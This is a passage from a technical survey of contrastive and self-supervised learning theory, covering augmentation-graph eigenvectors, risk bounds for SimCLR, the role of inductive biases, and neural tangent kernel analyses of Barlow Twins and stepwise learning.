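Here x and x⁺ are views of one photograph, and x⁻ is a view of another photograph drawn at random. Let w_x be the probability of view x, and w_{xx′} the weight of the link between x and x′. Apart from a constant, the loss equals

$$\sum_{x,x'} \left( \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\; f(x)\cdot f(x') \right)^2$$

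Expanding the square gives the two terms of the loss, plus a term that doesn't involve f. Training therefore uses products of representations to approximate the matrix whose entries are the fractions on the left. When all views are equally common, as here, this matrix is the table above. The best approximation with k coordinates uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, by a standard theorem in linear algebra.

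The six-view table has eigenvalues 1, 0.9, 0.325 (twice) and 0.225 (twice). The first eigenvector gives every view the same number. The second gives +1 to the cat views and −1 to the dog views, and its eigenvalue is high because two views of a photograph nearly always show the same animal. The loss of an encoder with two coordinates is lowest, at −1.81, when it maps every cat view to (1, 0.95) and every dog view to (1, −0.95), up to a rotation. Using an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.325 for the second coordinate would raise the loss to −1.11. Minimising the loss therefore separates cats from dogs, although training never uses a label.

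The proof generalises this. Let g(x) be 1 for cat views and 0 for dog views. Write g as a sum of eigenvectors with coefficients a_j, each eigenvector having a mean square of 1, and let γ_j be the eigenvalues. If all views are equally common, then

$$\sum_j (1 - \gamma_j)\,a_j^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(g(x) \ne g(x^+)\big)$$

The right-hand side is small if two views of a photograph rarely fall in different classes. Each eigenvector that the encoder leaves out has a factor of at least 1 − γ_{k+1}, so g can have only a small component along these eigenvectors. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.025 and 1 − γ₃ is 0.675, so a linear probe can reproduce g with a mean squared error of at most 0.037. Thresholding the probe's output at one half misclassifies a view only if the squared error there is at least 0.25, which can happen for at most 15% of views. In fact, the probe reproduces g exactly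 in this example.

The general theorem bounds the probe's error by about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms. Here α is the error of the best classifier that sees a single view, and ρ measures how well connected the graph is. If the representation has k coordinates, then however you divide the graph into k/2 pieces (rounded down), at least one piece has at least a share ρ of its link weight leading outside. In the example, α is 0.05, and ρ is 0.05 for two pieces and 0.45 for three. With four coordinates, the bound is therefore 0.05/0.05² = 20. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous and the direct calculation is much more informative.

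This account suggests that strong alterations help because they link more photographs within a class, which raises ρ. But if they are too strong, they remove the evidence of the class, which raises α. The account also allows a class to consist of several disconnected groups, such as breeds of dog, as long as the representation has more than twice as many coordinates as groups.

It is plausible that few links connect different classes, such as huskies and Birman cats. The connections within a class are harder to check, because they run through all possible photographs and not just those in the dataset. Two photographs in a real dataset almost never share a view, so the dataset's graph has almost no links between photographs. The encoder has to generalise to the missing links.

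For this step, HaoChen and colleagues assume that the set of available encoders includes one with the lowest possible loss and has limited Rademacher complexity, the measure that was useless for ordinary networks in the random-label experiment. Their estimate of the unlabelled data required also grows with the sixth power of the number of groups, a factor of 10¹⁸ for 1,000 groups. But the number of labelled examples required does not depend on the complexity of the encoder.

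### How strong are the numerical guarantees?

van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, calculated actual numbers for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. PAC-Bayes bounds normally require independent terms, but each photograph in a batch also serves as a wrong candidate for the others. One of their two bounds limits how much this matters. Replacing one of n photographs changes the average loss by at most b/n, where b depends on the batch size and the temperature. With batches of 250, b is about 10 at a temperature of 1 but about 1,140 at 0.2. Their other bound works better at low temperatures, and treats the sum over wrong candidates as close to its expected value.

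They trained a seven-layer network with random variation in its weights. They used 80% of the training photographs to choose the starting distribution and the remaining 20% to calculate the bounds, which hold with 96% confidence. The table shows the tighter of the two bounds on the SimCLR loss. For comparison, an encoder that gives every view the same output has a loss of ln 250, or about 5.52.

| Temperature | SimCLR loss on test images | Bound on that loss | Accuracy of linear probe |
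|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 5.20 | 63.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.64 | 5.33 | 69.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.26 | 5.49 | 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.71 | 6.22 | 72.8% |

These bounds are tighter than those from earlier methods. Standard PAC-Bayes bounds that count each batch as a single example give 7.1 to 10.2, and a bound that Nozawa and co-workers designed for dependent examples gives 27 to 48 when adapted to this loss. The new bounds also rule out a useless constant encoder at temperatures of 0.5 and above, though only just at 0.5. They do not rule it out at 0.2, where the probe is most accurate. A simpler measure, how often a view is closer to a wrong candidate than to its partner, gives a better result. At a temperature of 0.2, its bound is 9.3% and its test value is 2.0%, compared with about 50% for random outputs.

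To get from the SimCLR loss to classification, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar extend a theorem by Bao and co-workers. It assumes that both views have the same label, but not that they are independent. For K equally common classes, batches of m photographs and temperature τ, the best linear probe has a cross-entropy of at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\tau} + L + \ln\left(\frac{K}{m-1}\cosh^2\frac{1}{\tau}\right)$$

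where L is the SimCLR loss and σ is the average distance between a representation and its class mean. Unlike the bound by Arora and colleagues, this one does not deteriorate as the number of wrong candidates grows.

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. Giving each of ten classes a probability of one tenth gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. At a temperature of 1, L is 4.95 and the logarithm is −2.35, so the bound is at least 2.60, already above 2.30 before adding the spread σ. It is 4.03 at a temperature of 0.7. At 0.2, a second form of the theorem lowers it from 12.59 to 4.61. The probes' measured losses were 1.75 to 1.90 on the projection head's output, which the theorem covers, and 1.70 to 1.77 on the representation before it.

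These bounds are vacuous as guarantees about classification, because a probe with all its weights at zero would satisfy them. Only the bounds on the contrastive loss can be called non-vacuous. They lie below the highest value that loss can take, and in some cases below the loss of a constant encoder. Better training would hardly help, because the weakness is in the theorem that links the two losses. Even if an encoder mapped each class to a single point and spaced the ten points evenly, the classification bound would be about 2.25 at a temperature of 1 and 2.64 at 0.7.

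### Is contrastive training almost supervised?

Collisions are rare when there are many classes, so removing them should change little. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, make this precise. They compare a contrastive loss close to SimCLR's with a supervised version that uses labels only to leave out wrong candidates from the same class. For C classes of equal size, the contrastive loss is never lower than the supervised one, and exceeds it by at most

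$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The similarity between two outputs lies between −1 and 1, so each term in the denominator of the contrastive loss lies between 1/e and e. The term for a photograph of the same class can therefore be at most e² times as large as the term for a photograph of another class. For any encoder and any data, this limits the gap between the contrastive and supervised losses to at most 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for 1,000. In experiments, the gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of classes, and training on the contrastive loss brought the supervised loss close to the value that direct training achieved.

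The formula is for a temperature of 1. For a temperature τ, e² becomes e^{2/τ} by the same argument. SimCLR had its best probe result in the earlier table at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the limit for 1,000 classes rises from 0.007 to about 13.

A small gap also doesn't explain why the encoder finds the real classes, because the theorem holds for every division of the photographs into groups of the same sizes, including random ones. The paper proves that the supervised loss is lowest when each class shrinks to a single point and the points are evenly spaced. But the contrastive loss is just as close to the supervised loss for random classes, and that supervised loss is lowest when each random class shrinks to its own point. An encoder can't shrink both the real and the random classes to separate points, so something else must favour the real classes, whether the photographs,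 the alterations or the network.

### Which tasks survive?

In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra and colleagues prove exactly which tasks a representation suits if it is trained on an idealised loss. The loss rewards agreement between two views, and requires the r output coordinates to be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Call a function of a view stable if its value for one view predicts its value for another view of the same photograph well. The best encoder keeps the r most stable uncorrelated functions. These are again eigenvectors, and when all views are equally common, they are eigenvectors of the matrix in the six-view table. The constant eigenvector is excluded because each output must have mean 0.

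This gives a formula for the quantity B from their few-shot bound, which measures how much of a two-class task a linear probe can recover. If η(x) is again the expected label given view x, and ψ₁, …, ψ_r are the most stable functions, then

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\,\psi_j(x)]\big)^2$$

In the six-view graph, η is 0.9 for cat views and −0.9 for dog views because some photographs are ambiguous. An encoder with one coordinate keeps the division into cats and dogs, and B is 0.81, which is all the signal in a single view. Suppose instead that the label depends on whether a photograph tends to produce views 1 and 4 or views 3 and 6, regardless of the animal. B is then 0 with one coordinate, and no amount of labelled data will help. An encoder with three coordinates recovers all the information about this task that a single view contains.

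B also determines how well the two classes separate along the line between their means. The sum of the two within-class variances along this line, divided by the squared distance between the means, is exactly (1 − B)/(2B), or about 0.12 for the cats and dogs. This ratio falls to zero as B approaches 1, even though the classes may remain widely spread in other directions. A linear probe can therefore work well without each class shrinking to a point.

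Luthra and colleagues tested this on the 40 attributes in CelebA. The most recoverable attributes reached a B close to 1 with a moderate number of coordinates, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, they calculated the stable functions without labels. The functions they kept accounted for most of each task's measured B, with a median error below 0.05. But they found these functions within the encoders' outputs, so the test does not show that training found the most stable functions of the images themselves.

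The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and two equally common classes. It also doesn't identify the useful tasks in advance. The alterations determine which functions are stable, but only the labels can show whether a particular task depends on those functions.

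## Can an explanation leave out the network and how it is trained?

An explanation can leave out the network only if views of different images overlap enough to show which images belong together. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that when views of different images never coincide, a linear probe's accuracy can range from perfect to little better than guessing across encoders with the same contrastive loss. The paper also finds that different architectures and training algorithms can reach similar losses but learn very different representations.

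### The same loss for useful and useless arrangements

Their argument concerns guarantees that bound the probe's error using only the contrastive loss, the number of output coordinates, and facts about the images, views and labels. Such a guarantee gives the same bound for any two encoders with the same loss and number of coordinates, whatever networks compute them.

The argument also assumes that views are disjoint, meaning that no view could have come from two different images. For example, an encoder could give all views of an image the same output and place four images, two of cats and two of dogs, at the corners of a square, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each view then has a similarity of 1 to the other view of the same image, and of 0, 0 and −1 to views of the other three images. If a batch contains all four images, SimCLR's loss at a temperature of 1 is about 1.01.

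All 24 ways of placing the four images at the corners have the same loss, because each image always has two neighbours and one opposite. In 16 of them the cats are at neighbouring corners, and a line separates them from the dogs. In the other 8 the cats are at opposite corners, and the best line gets only three images right. A guarantee based on the loss must cover all 24 placements, so it can't bound the error below 25%, even when the probe is perfect. Shi, Chen and colleagues use the same square in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023), and note that it is an optimal arrangement of unit vectors in the plane for their contrastive loss.

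For N equally likely images, half in each class, the proof has three steps:

1. Giving every view of an image the average of that image's outputs cannot raise the loss, by Jensen's inequality.
2. Exchanging these averages among the images leaves the loss unchanged.
3. There are nearly 2^N ways to divide N images into two equal classes, but a linear function of d coordinates can produce only about N^d different labellings. If d log N is much smaller than N, some exchange must therefore leave the true labels far from anything a probe can produce.

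The best probe's error after such an exchange is at least ½ minus a constant times √(d log N / N). For d = 2,048 coordinates and N = 1.28 million images, the constants in the proof give an error of at least about 39%. Averaging would shorten the outputs, so when they must have unit length, the proof instead exchanges them view by view, giving each crop of one image the output of the matching crop of another.

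The N images here are the whole population, so more data would not help. Saunshi and colleagues point out that the network therefore plays a different role than in ordinary generalisation, where the problem is to get from a sample to the population.

The argument may not apply to a bound that measures something else about the encoder. For example, the classification bound by van Elst and Ghoshdastidar includes the spread of each class, which is large after a bad exchange. But measuring that spread requires labels, and their theorem doesn't explain why training without labels would keep it small.

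### How a limited encoder can break the tie

Limiting the encoder, for example to linear functions, helps only if the limit suits the task. Suppose we describe each image in the square by two numbers that the alterations never change. The cats are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the dogs are (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A linear encoder sends opposite points to opposite corners, so the cat (2, 1) must end up opposite the dog (−2, −1). Only 8 of the 24 placements satisfy this, and a line separates cats from dogs in all of them. But if the task were to separate (2, 1) and (−2, −1) from the other two images, no line could do it in any of the 8.

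Saunshi and colleagues tested this on a larger problem. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the first 10. A view keeps those 10 and multiplies the other 40 by random factors between 0 and 1. The signs never change, so no two inputs share a view. The table compares two encoders that exist in theory with three that the researchers trained.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
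|---|---|---|
| Ideal encoder | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious encoder | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss and the best probe accuracy of the three trained encoders. A nonlinear network can recover the signs of all 50 numbers, so favouring the 10 that matter barely lowers its loss. A linear encoder can't undo the scaling, so the simplest way for it to make views agree is to rely on the 10 unscaled numbers.

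Their theorem for linear encoders makes this precise. For each input coordinate, calculate the share of its mean square that comes from the alterations. This share is 0 for the first 10 coordinates. For the other 40, the mean square is 1/3, and averaging over views first reduces it to 1/4, so the share is 1/4. If the label is one of the first 10 coordinates and the encoder has at least 10 outputs, the probe's error is at most

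$$32 \times 10 \times (L - L_{\text{lin}})$$

where L is the encoder's spectral contrastive loss and L_lin is the lowest loss of any linear encoder. Getting within 0.0003 of L_lin therefore guarantees an error below 10%. The comparison is with the best linear encoder, so the guarantee holds even if nonlinear encoders reach much lower losses. The general theorem adds a penalty if the input features can't express the label or if the alterations make the label ambiguous.

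### Images and text

Saunshi and colleagues compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches with fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10. With all of SimCLR's alterations, the relation between loss and probe accuracy was much the same for all three architectures. The relation differed more between architectures when the researchers removed random cropping and flipping.

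The agreement under full alterations does not show that the loss alone is enough. To find a counterexample, the researchers used the labels to subtract each class's average output before computing the loss. The resulting encoder had a low loss under the usual alterations but poor probe accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't do this, but the example shows that such an encoder exists.

In another test they replaced 16 pixels of every view with a code computed from the original image, which made the views disjoint. The transformer and the Mixer reached much lower losses than the ResNet, but their probe accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet ignored the code and had good probe accuracy, although its loss was far from the minimum. All these measurements used new images, so overfitting doesn't explain them. They seem to have been taken at the output of the projection head, the layer that the theorems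 describe but engineers discard.

Experiments on text gave similar results. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, a bag-of-words model that averages word vectors scored about 90% with every type of view. A transformer trained on views with 30% of the words missing reached a very low loss but failed to classify the articles by topic. Shuffling the remaining words helped the transformer, but it still scored below the bag-of-words model. When each view was one half of the article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed.

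A plot of two-dimensional outputs shows what went wrong in the transformer trained with missing words. The transformer gave views of the same article almost identical outputs, but its outputs had the same distribution for all four topics, as the shuffling argument predicts.

### Do views of different images overlap?

Defenders of the augmentation graph can reply that real views do overlap, through chains of similar photographs. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images a view came from. All the images belonged to the same class, because the theory needs overlap within classes. The network was right on over 99.5% of new views, even with all of SimCLR's alterations.

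Overlap this small makes the guarantee by HaoChen and colleagues very weak. The guarantee divides by 1 − γ_{k+1}, where γ_{k+1} is the largest eigenvalue that an encoder with k coordinates leaves out. If a classifier can identify the source image with an error rate of e, and k is small compared with the number of images, this divisor is at most about 2e. For an error rate of 0.5%, the divisor is at most about 0.01, compared with 0.675 in the six-view example. Another term divides by the square of a similar quantity, so for the guarantee to be useful, the encoder's loss would have to be within about 0.0001 of the minimum, ignoring constants.

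The test doesn't settle the question, because the graph includes every possible photograph. Identifying an image among all of them would be much harder than among 5,000, and a large enough population could contain the links missing among the 5,000. But the text experiments also count against overlap as the main explanation. When Saunshi and colleagues allowed the full article as a view alongside its two halves, the transformer and the recurrent network both began to do well, even though adding it makes overlap between articles less likely.

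Networks may instead give similar images similar outputs even if the images never share a view. *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?* (2023) reports that visually similar images get similar representations whether or not they belong to the same class. Most of an image's close neighbours share its class, so classes form dense local clusters, but images of the same class can be far apart if they look different.

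### Separating the views from the network

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, set out the bounds for arbitrary encoders mentioned earlier. They object to mixing the effects of views and network in one guarantee, partly because nobody has a good measure of complexity for neural networks. Their bound on the mean squared error is

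$$\frac{9t^2(t+\varepsilon)}{(1-t^2)(1-\varepsilon)}B^2 + \frac{c\,\kappa\,(B^2 + \sigma B)}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{S}{n}}$$

Here ε measures how much the target changes between views of an image, B limits the target's size, σ is the strength of the label noise, n is the number of labelled examples and c is a constant. The trace gap t² measures how far the encoder's k outputs fall short of the most stable functions, and is at least γ_{k+1}. S is the sum of the k + 1 largest eigenvalues. κ depends only on the alterations and is smaller when they remove more of the information that identifies an image.

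In the six-view example, the best encoder with two coordinates has a trace gap of 0.325, and ε is 0.1 for telling cats from dogs. These values make the left-hand term about 3.2B², which is larger than the error from always predicting zero. Zhai and colleagues note that the factor of 9 can shrink almost to 1 if the other term grows, which would reduce the left-hand term to about 0.36B².

This result does not contradict Saunshi and colleagues, because it requires t to be below 1. If views are disjoint, the largest eigenvalues are all 1, and t is 1 for every encoder that gives each image's views a single output. Useful and shuffled arrangements therefore have the same trace gap, and the theorem applies to neither. When views overlap, the network affects the bound through t. The theorem separates the network's role from that of the views, but it doesn't explain why training would make t small.

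The views can also make the bound very weak. For lists of 50 numbers that are each +1 or −1, hiding a random half gives κ² = 1.5^50, or about 640 million. Ignoring constants, the right-hand term then stays above B² until there are more than 640 million labelled examples. Hiding a continuous block of half the list instead lowers κ² to at most 34 million, and flipping a quarter of the remaining signs as well lowers it to at most about 4,300. Zhai and colleagues suspect that κ² does not grow exponentially with the number of coordinates for real data, because such data vary in far fewer ways than that number suggests.

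The best strength for the alterations depends on the task. Zhai and colleagues pretrained language models with different shares of the words masked, then fine-tuned them. Masking 15% of the words worked best for matching questions to answers, and 40% worked best for judging sentiment.

Their theorems also assume that the encoder averages its outputs over all views of an image, but engineers usually feed in the unaltered image once. How a network trained on views treats that image depends on its architecture, so even this approach leaves something for a theory of networks to explain.

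### When unlimited data are not enough

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, study whether contrastive training recovers the hidden variables that generated the data. They represent these variables as a point z drawn uniformly from a sphere, and draw a second point near z to generate the matching view. Their diversity condition holds if the second point can land anywhere on the sphere, however rarely. They prove that, when this condition holds and the second point follows a standard bell-shaped distribution around z, every encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers the sphere up to rotation or reflection. The proof places no limit on the architecture, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

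Real alterations usually leave some hidden variables unchanged. Write z = (u, v), where both views share u and only v changes. An encoder can then make the two views' outputs more similar by shrinking v slightly and rescaling the result to unit length. Suppose u and v each contribute half of the squared length of z, and the two views' values of v have a cosine of 0.5. The similarity between the views is 0.75, and shrinking v by 10% raises it to about 0.78. Shrinking v also spreads the outputs less evenly, which raises the loss, but if v shrinks by a small enough amount, the gain in similarity lowers the loss by more. This encoder therefore has a lower loss than any encoder that preserves distances, however much data there is.

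Zaliaduonis and colleagues also tried a corrected loss, which takes the wrong candidates only from points with the same u. Encoders that preserve distances minimise this loss, but other encoders may too. The table shows, for an ordinary sphere, the share of variance in the hidden variables that a linear function of the representation can recover. In all but the first column of results, the two views share one of the three coordinates.

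| How the hidden point generates the data | Diverse views, general network | Restricted views, general network | Restricted views, corrected loss | Restricted views, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Separate rotation of patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |

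A linear function that recovered only the coordinate that never changed between views would score about 0.33. The score was 0.06, so a linear function could hardly recover even that coordinate. This is much worse than the mild shrinking in the proof, and looks more like the shuffled square.

The matched encoders show that a strong enough inductive bias can solve the problem, but the researchers designed each one to reverse the process that generated the data, which nobody can do for photographs. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. The ResNet did best and the fully connected network worst under every set of alterations, and the gap widened when they removed cropping. This fits the theory, but the hidden variables of photographs are unknown, so probe accuracy tests it only indirectly.

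### Serving many tasks or needing few labels

An inductive bias that suits one task may not suit another, and the choice of pretraining data raises a similar problem. Shi and colleagues study linear encoders pretrained on an even mixture of data from T tasks. All the tasks share some features, and each also has features of its own. The encoder has a fixed total weight to divide among all these features. In their main example, half of each task's features are shared. The encoder gives each shared feature a squared weight of 1 and each task-specific feature a squared weight of only 1/T.

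A probe needs large weights to read such weak features, and learning large weights reliably takes more labels. With many tasks, the error bound grows in proportion to √T, so keeping it constant takes about T times as many labels. An encoder pretrained on one task's data does not need these extra labels, but it lacks the features specific to the other tasks, and no number of labels can restore them.

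Shi and colleagues pretrained MoCo v2 on images similar to CIFAR-10, then added house numbers, traffic signs and small ImageNet photographs to the pretraining data. The probe's average accuracy across the four pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%. The fall was about as large when the probe was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, which suggests that the encoder had lost some useful features rather than only weakened them. With fine-tuning, accuracy in the same comparison fell only from 93.58% to 92.92%, so the trade-off matters much more for a frozen encoder.

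### Is implicit bias the missing part?

A useful theory has to connect the images that the alterations link, the encoders that training tends to find, and the tasks that suit those encoders. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, partly do this by studying the encoder with the lowest loss within a limited set of functions. They assume that the set can separate the groups of images that matter but can't split the images into too many smaller groups.

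The second assumption is hard to defend for overparameterised networks if the set contains every function the network can represent. Networks that can fit random labels on ImageNet can split its photographs into classes in almost any way. Any useful limit must therefore come largely from which functions training finds, which is the subject of research on implicit bias.

Some evidence suggests that the implicit biases known from supervised learning are relevant. Weight decay made the probe on the two-layer network's representations much more accurate but barely changed the loss, so a preference for small weights can favour better representations. In a very wide network, the kernel would determine which functions need only small weights.

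But the theorems about minimum-norm and maximum-margin solutions are about which function is chosen among those that fit the training labels, and labels for more examples would rule out many of those functions. In contrastive learning, however, useful and useless encoders can have the same loss even on the whole population. A theorem would have to show that the network's inductive bias favours encoders that separate the classes, even though the loss contains no information about them.

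A theory that only predicts which minimiser training finds can't explain encoders that work well without reaching the minimum. The linear encoder in the table and the ResNet trained on images with hidden codes both outperformed networks with lower losses.

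## What does a very wide network learn from a self-supervised loss?

When a very wide network with one hidden layer trains on a simplified Barlow Twins loss, it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. From small starting weights, such a model learns the directions in which paired views vary together most strongly, one at a time. In this idealised case, theorists can therefore predict which encoder training will find among the many with the same loss. That encoder depends on both the views and the network's features. This analysis does not extend to every self-supervised loss, because some contrastive losses drive even very wide networks out of the lazy regime, in which features stay almost fixed.

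### Why the kernel may not stay fixed

Theorists first proved that the NTK of a very wide network stays almost constant for squared error and a few other supervised losses. Many who studied self-supervised losses then assumed the same. Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks*, explain why this needs a separate proof. For a network with M hidden units, the usual argument has three steps:

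1. While the weights stay within a distance R of their starting values, the network is nearly linear in its weights, with second derivatives of order R/√M at most.
2. The NTK then changes by at most about R²/√M.
3. Training finishes within a distance R that does not grow with M.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for any loss, but step 3 holds only for some. With squared error, the loss of a wide network is steep wherever it is high, so the weights reach a solution without moving far. A self-supervised loss may have no minimum, and the weights can then grow without limit.

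Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that this can happen in a linear network with one input and one output. The output is f(x) = ax, where a = w·v/√M, and w and v are lists of M weights. The loss is the average of f(x)(f(x⁻) − f(x⁺)), where x⁺ is a matching view and x⁻ a wrong candidate. This equals −ca², where c is the average of x(x⁺ − x⁻), so if c is positive, the network can always lower the loss by making a larger. The kernel is K(x, x′) = kxx′ with k = (‖w‖² + ‖v‖²)/M, and training with infinitesimally small steps gives

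$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2cka, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \frac{8ca^2}{M}$$

At the start, k is about 2, and the factor 1/M keeps it nearly constant. But a grows exponentially, and once a² is comparable to M, k grows too. Both reach infinity in a finite time, roughly ln(2√M)/(4c) if a starts at 1. Increasing the width from 10,000 hidden units to a million lengthens this time by only 43%.

SimCLR's cosine similarity prevents this, because lengthening the outputs does not change the angles between them. For losses based on cosine similarity, Anil and colleagues prove that the NTK changes by at most about (log M)³/M^(1/6) during the first M^(1/6) steps of gradient descent. With a million hidden units, this bound covers only ten steps. In their experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits, the kernel seemed to stay nearly constant for longer, and networks with three hidden layers behaved similarly. It is still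 an open question whether the kernel stays constant until training ends. Even a constant kernel would not give a formula for what the network learns from SimCLR's loss.

### Barlow Twins keeps the kernel nearly fixed

For Barlow Twins, Fleissner and colleagues prove that the kernel stays nearly constant until the loss is as close to zero as desired. They simplify the loss by using average products instead of correlations. For N pairs of views and k outputs, it is

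$$L = \lVert C - I \rVert^2, \qquad C = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^N \left( f(x_n) f(x_n^+)^\top + f(x_n^+) f(x_n)^\top \right)$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The theorem assumes one hidden layer with a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh, inputs of unit length, random Gaussian starting weights and infinitesimally small training steps. The kernel matrix of the training views must be invertible at the start, and the loss must start below 1. With high probability, the NTK then changes by at most about R²/√M, with an R that does not depend on M.

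The condition on the starting loss keeps training from stalling. With one output, L = (1 − C)². Training never raises L, so C stays at or above 1 − √L(0), where L(0) is the starting loss. This keeps the outputs away from zero, where the gradient would vanish. The loss therefore falls at least exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the width. The proof also bounds how fast the weights move, so they cannot travel far before training ends.

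With several outputs, this condition is restrictive. If all the outputs start near zero, C is also near zero and the loss starts near k, which would be 128 for a network with as many outputs as SimCLR's. The theorem therefore excludes the small starting weights that the theory of stepwise learning requires. Fleissner and colleagues think the condition is probably unnecessary, and they did not impose it in their MNIST experiments. With one output and between 10 and 1,000 training pairs, the kernel hardly changed once the network had about 1,000 hidden units. More pairs did not require a wider network in these experiments, although the proof suggests they might.

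They also bound the loss on new pairs, which compares C, averaged over the whole population, with the identity matrix. The bound covers only the pretraining loss, and it weakens with the fourth power of the limit on the size of the weights.

### Which zero-loss encoder does training find?

Once the kernel is fixed, the encoder is f(x) = Wφ(x), where the features φ(x) are fixed and training changes only the matrix W. Let Γ be the average of φ(x)φ(x⁺)ᵀ over the training pairs, made symmetric by averaging it with its transpose. This cross-moment matrix measures how strongly the features of one view vary with those of the other view in the pair. Since C = WΓWᵀ, the loss is zero whenever WΓWᵀ = I, and many matrices W satisfy this.

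Among these, the W with the smallest norm has a simple form. Let γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Γ and u₁, u₂, … its eigenvectors. With one output, W is a single row w. If w has components w_j along the eigenvectors, zero loss requires

$$1 = \sum_j \gamma_j w_j^2 \le \gamma_1 \sum_j w_j^2$$

The squared norm of w is therefore at least 1/γ₁. If γ₁ is larger than the other eigenvalues, only u₁/√γ₁ and its negative reach this minimum. With k outputs, the smallest solution has rows u₁/√γ₁, …, u_k/√γ_k, up to a rotation that does not affect a linear probe. The loss can reach zero only if Γ has at least k positive eigenvalues.

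Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) derive this solution in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* and rewrite it in terms of the kernel, so we don't need to list the features of an infinitely wide network. If the two views are always identical, the solution reduces to kernel PCA, which is PCA applied to the features φ(x) instead of the raw inputs.

### How a change of views changes the direction

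In the earlier example of the two clouds, only the horizontal coordinate (variance 2) separates the classes, but the vertical one has more variance (3). Suppose the features are the two coordinates and the encoder has one output. Γ is then diagonal, and the smallest solution uses whichever coordinate has the larger diagonal entry.

| How the pair of views is made | Horizontal entry of Γ | Vertical entry of Γ | Direction learned | Accuracy of a threshold |
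|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2 | 3 | vertical | 50% |
| Independent noise added to each copy | 2 | 3 | vertical | 50% |
| Vertical coordinate set to zero in a random half of the copies | 2 | 0.75 | horizontal | 84% |
| The same, after doubling every vertical coordinate | 2 | 3 | vertical | 50% |

Independent noise of any strength averages out of Γ, so it has no effect in this linear model. But deleting the vertical coordinate reduces its entry in Γ from 3 to 0.75, because both copies keep the coordinate in only a quarter of the pairs.

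In the third row, an encoder that uses only the vertical coordinate can also reach zero loss, but its squared weight is 1.33, compared with 0.5 for the horizontal one. A preference for small weights therefore selects the useful encoder, which is what the argument by Saunshi and colleagues requires of an inductive bias. But the same preference can also favour the useless encoder, as in the fourth row. Doubling the vertical coordinate adds no information, but it lets the encoder use that coordinate with smaller weights. In a wide network, the architecture sets the scale of the features in much the same way.

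Esser and colleagues give an example with curved features. Their data lie on two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one for each class, and a classifier receives 15 labels. The classifier is about 70% accurate when trained directly on the coordinates. Kernel PCA learns an uninformative representation no matter how many unlabelled points it receives. VICReg almost separates the classes with 1,000 unlabelled points, even when the only augmentation is deleting each coordinate with probability one half.

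### One dimension at a time

The smallest solution matters only if training finds it. Simon and colleagues solve the training exactly when W starts out aligned with the leading eigenvectors. If s_j is the weight on eigenvector j, then

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = 4\gamma_j s_j\,(1 - \gamma_j s_j^2)$$

A small weight grows like e^{4γ_j t} until γ_j s_j² approaches 1, and then it stops. The product γ_j s_j² passes one half at about

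$$t_j = \frac{1}{8\gamma_j}\ln\frac{1}{\gamma_j s_j(0)^2}$$

Making the initial weights ten times smaller only adds to the logarithm, so the time at which the network learns each direction depends mainly on that direction's eigenvalue. If the example in the third row of the table has two outputs and both weights start at 0.001, the encoder learns the horizontal direction at about t = 0.82 and the vertical one at about t = 2.35. The loss falls from 2 to 1 with the first and to 0 with the second. Stopping at t = 1.5 would leave an encoder that uses almost only the horizontal coordinate.

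For other small starting weights, Simon and colleagues give an informal derivation in which the leading directions grow fastest and fill the available outputs before the rest become large enough to matter. Fleissner and colleagues point out that nobody has yet proved in general that a linearised network reaches this solution.

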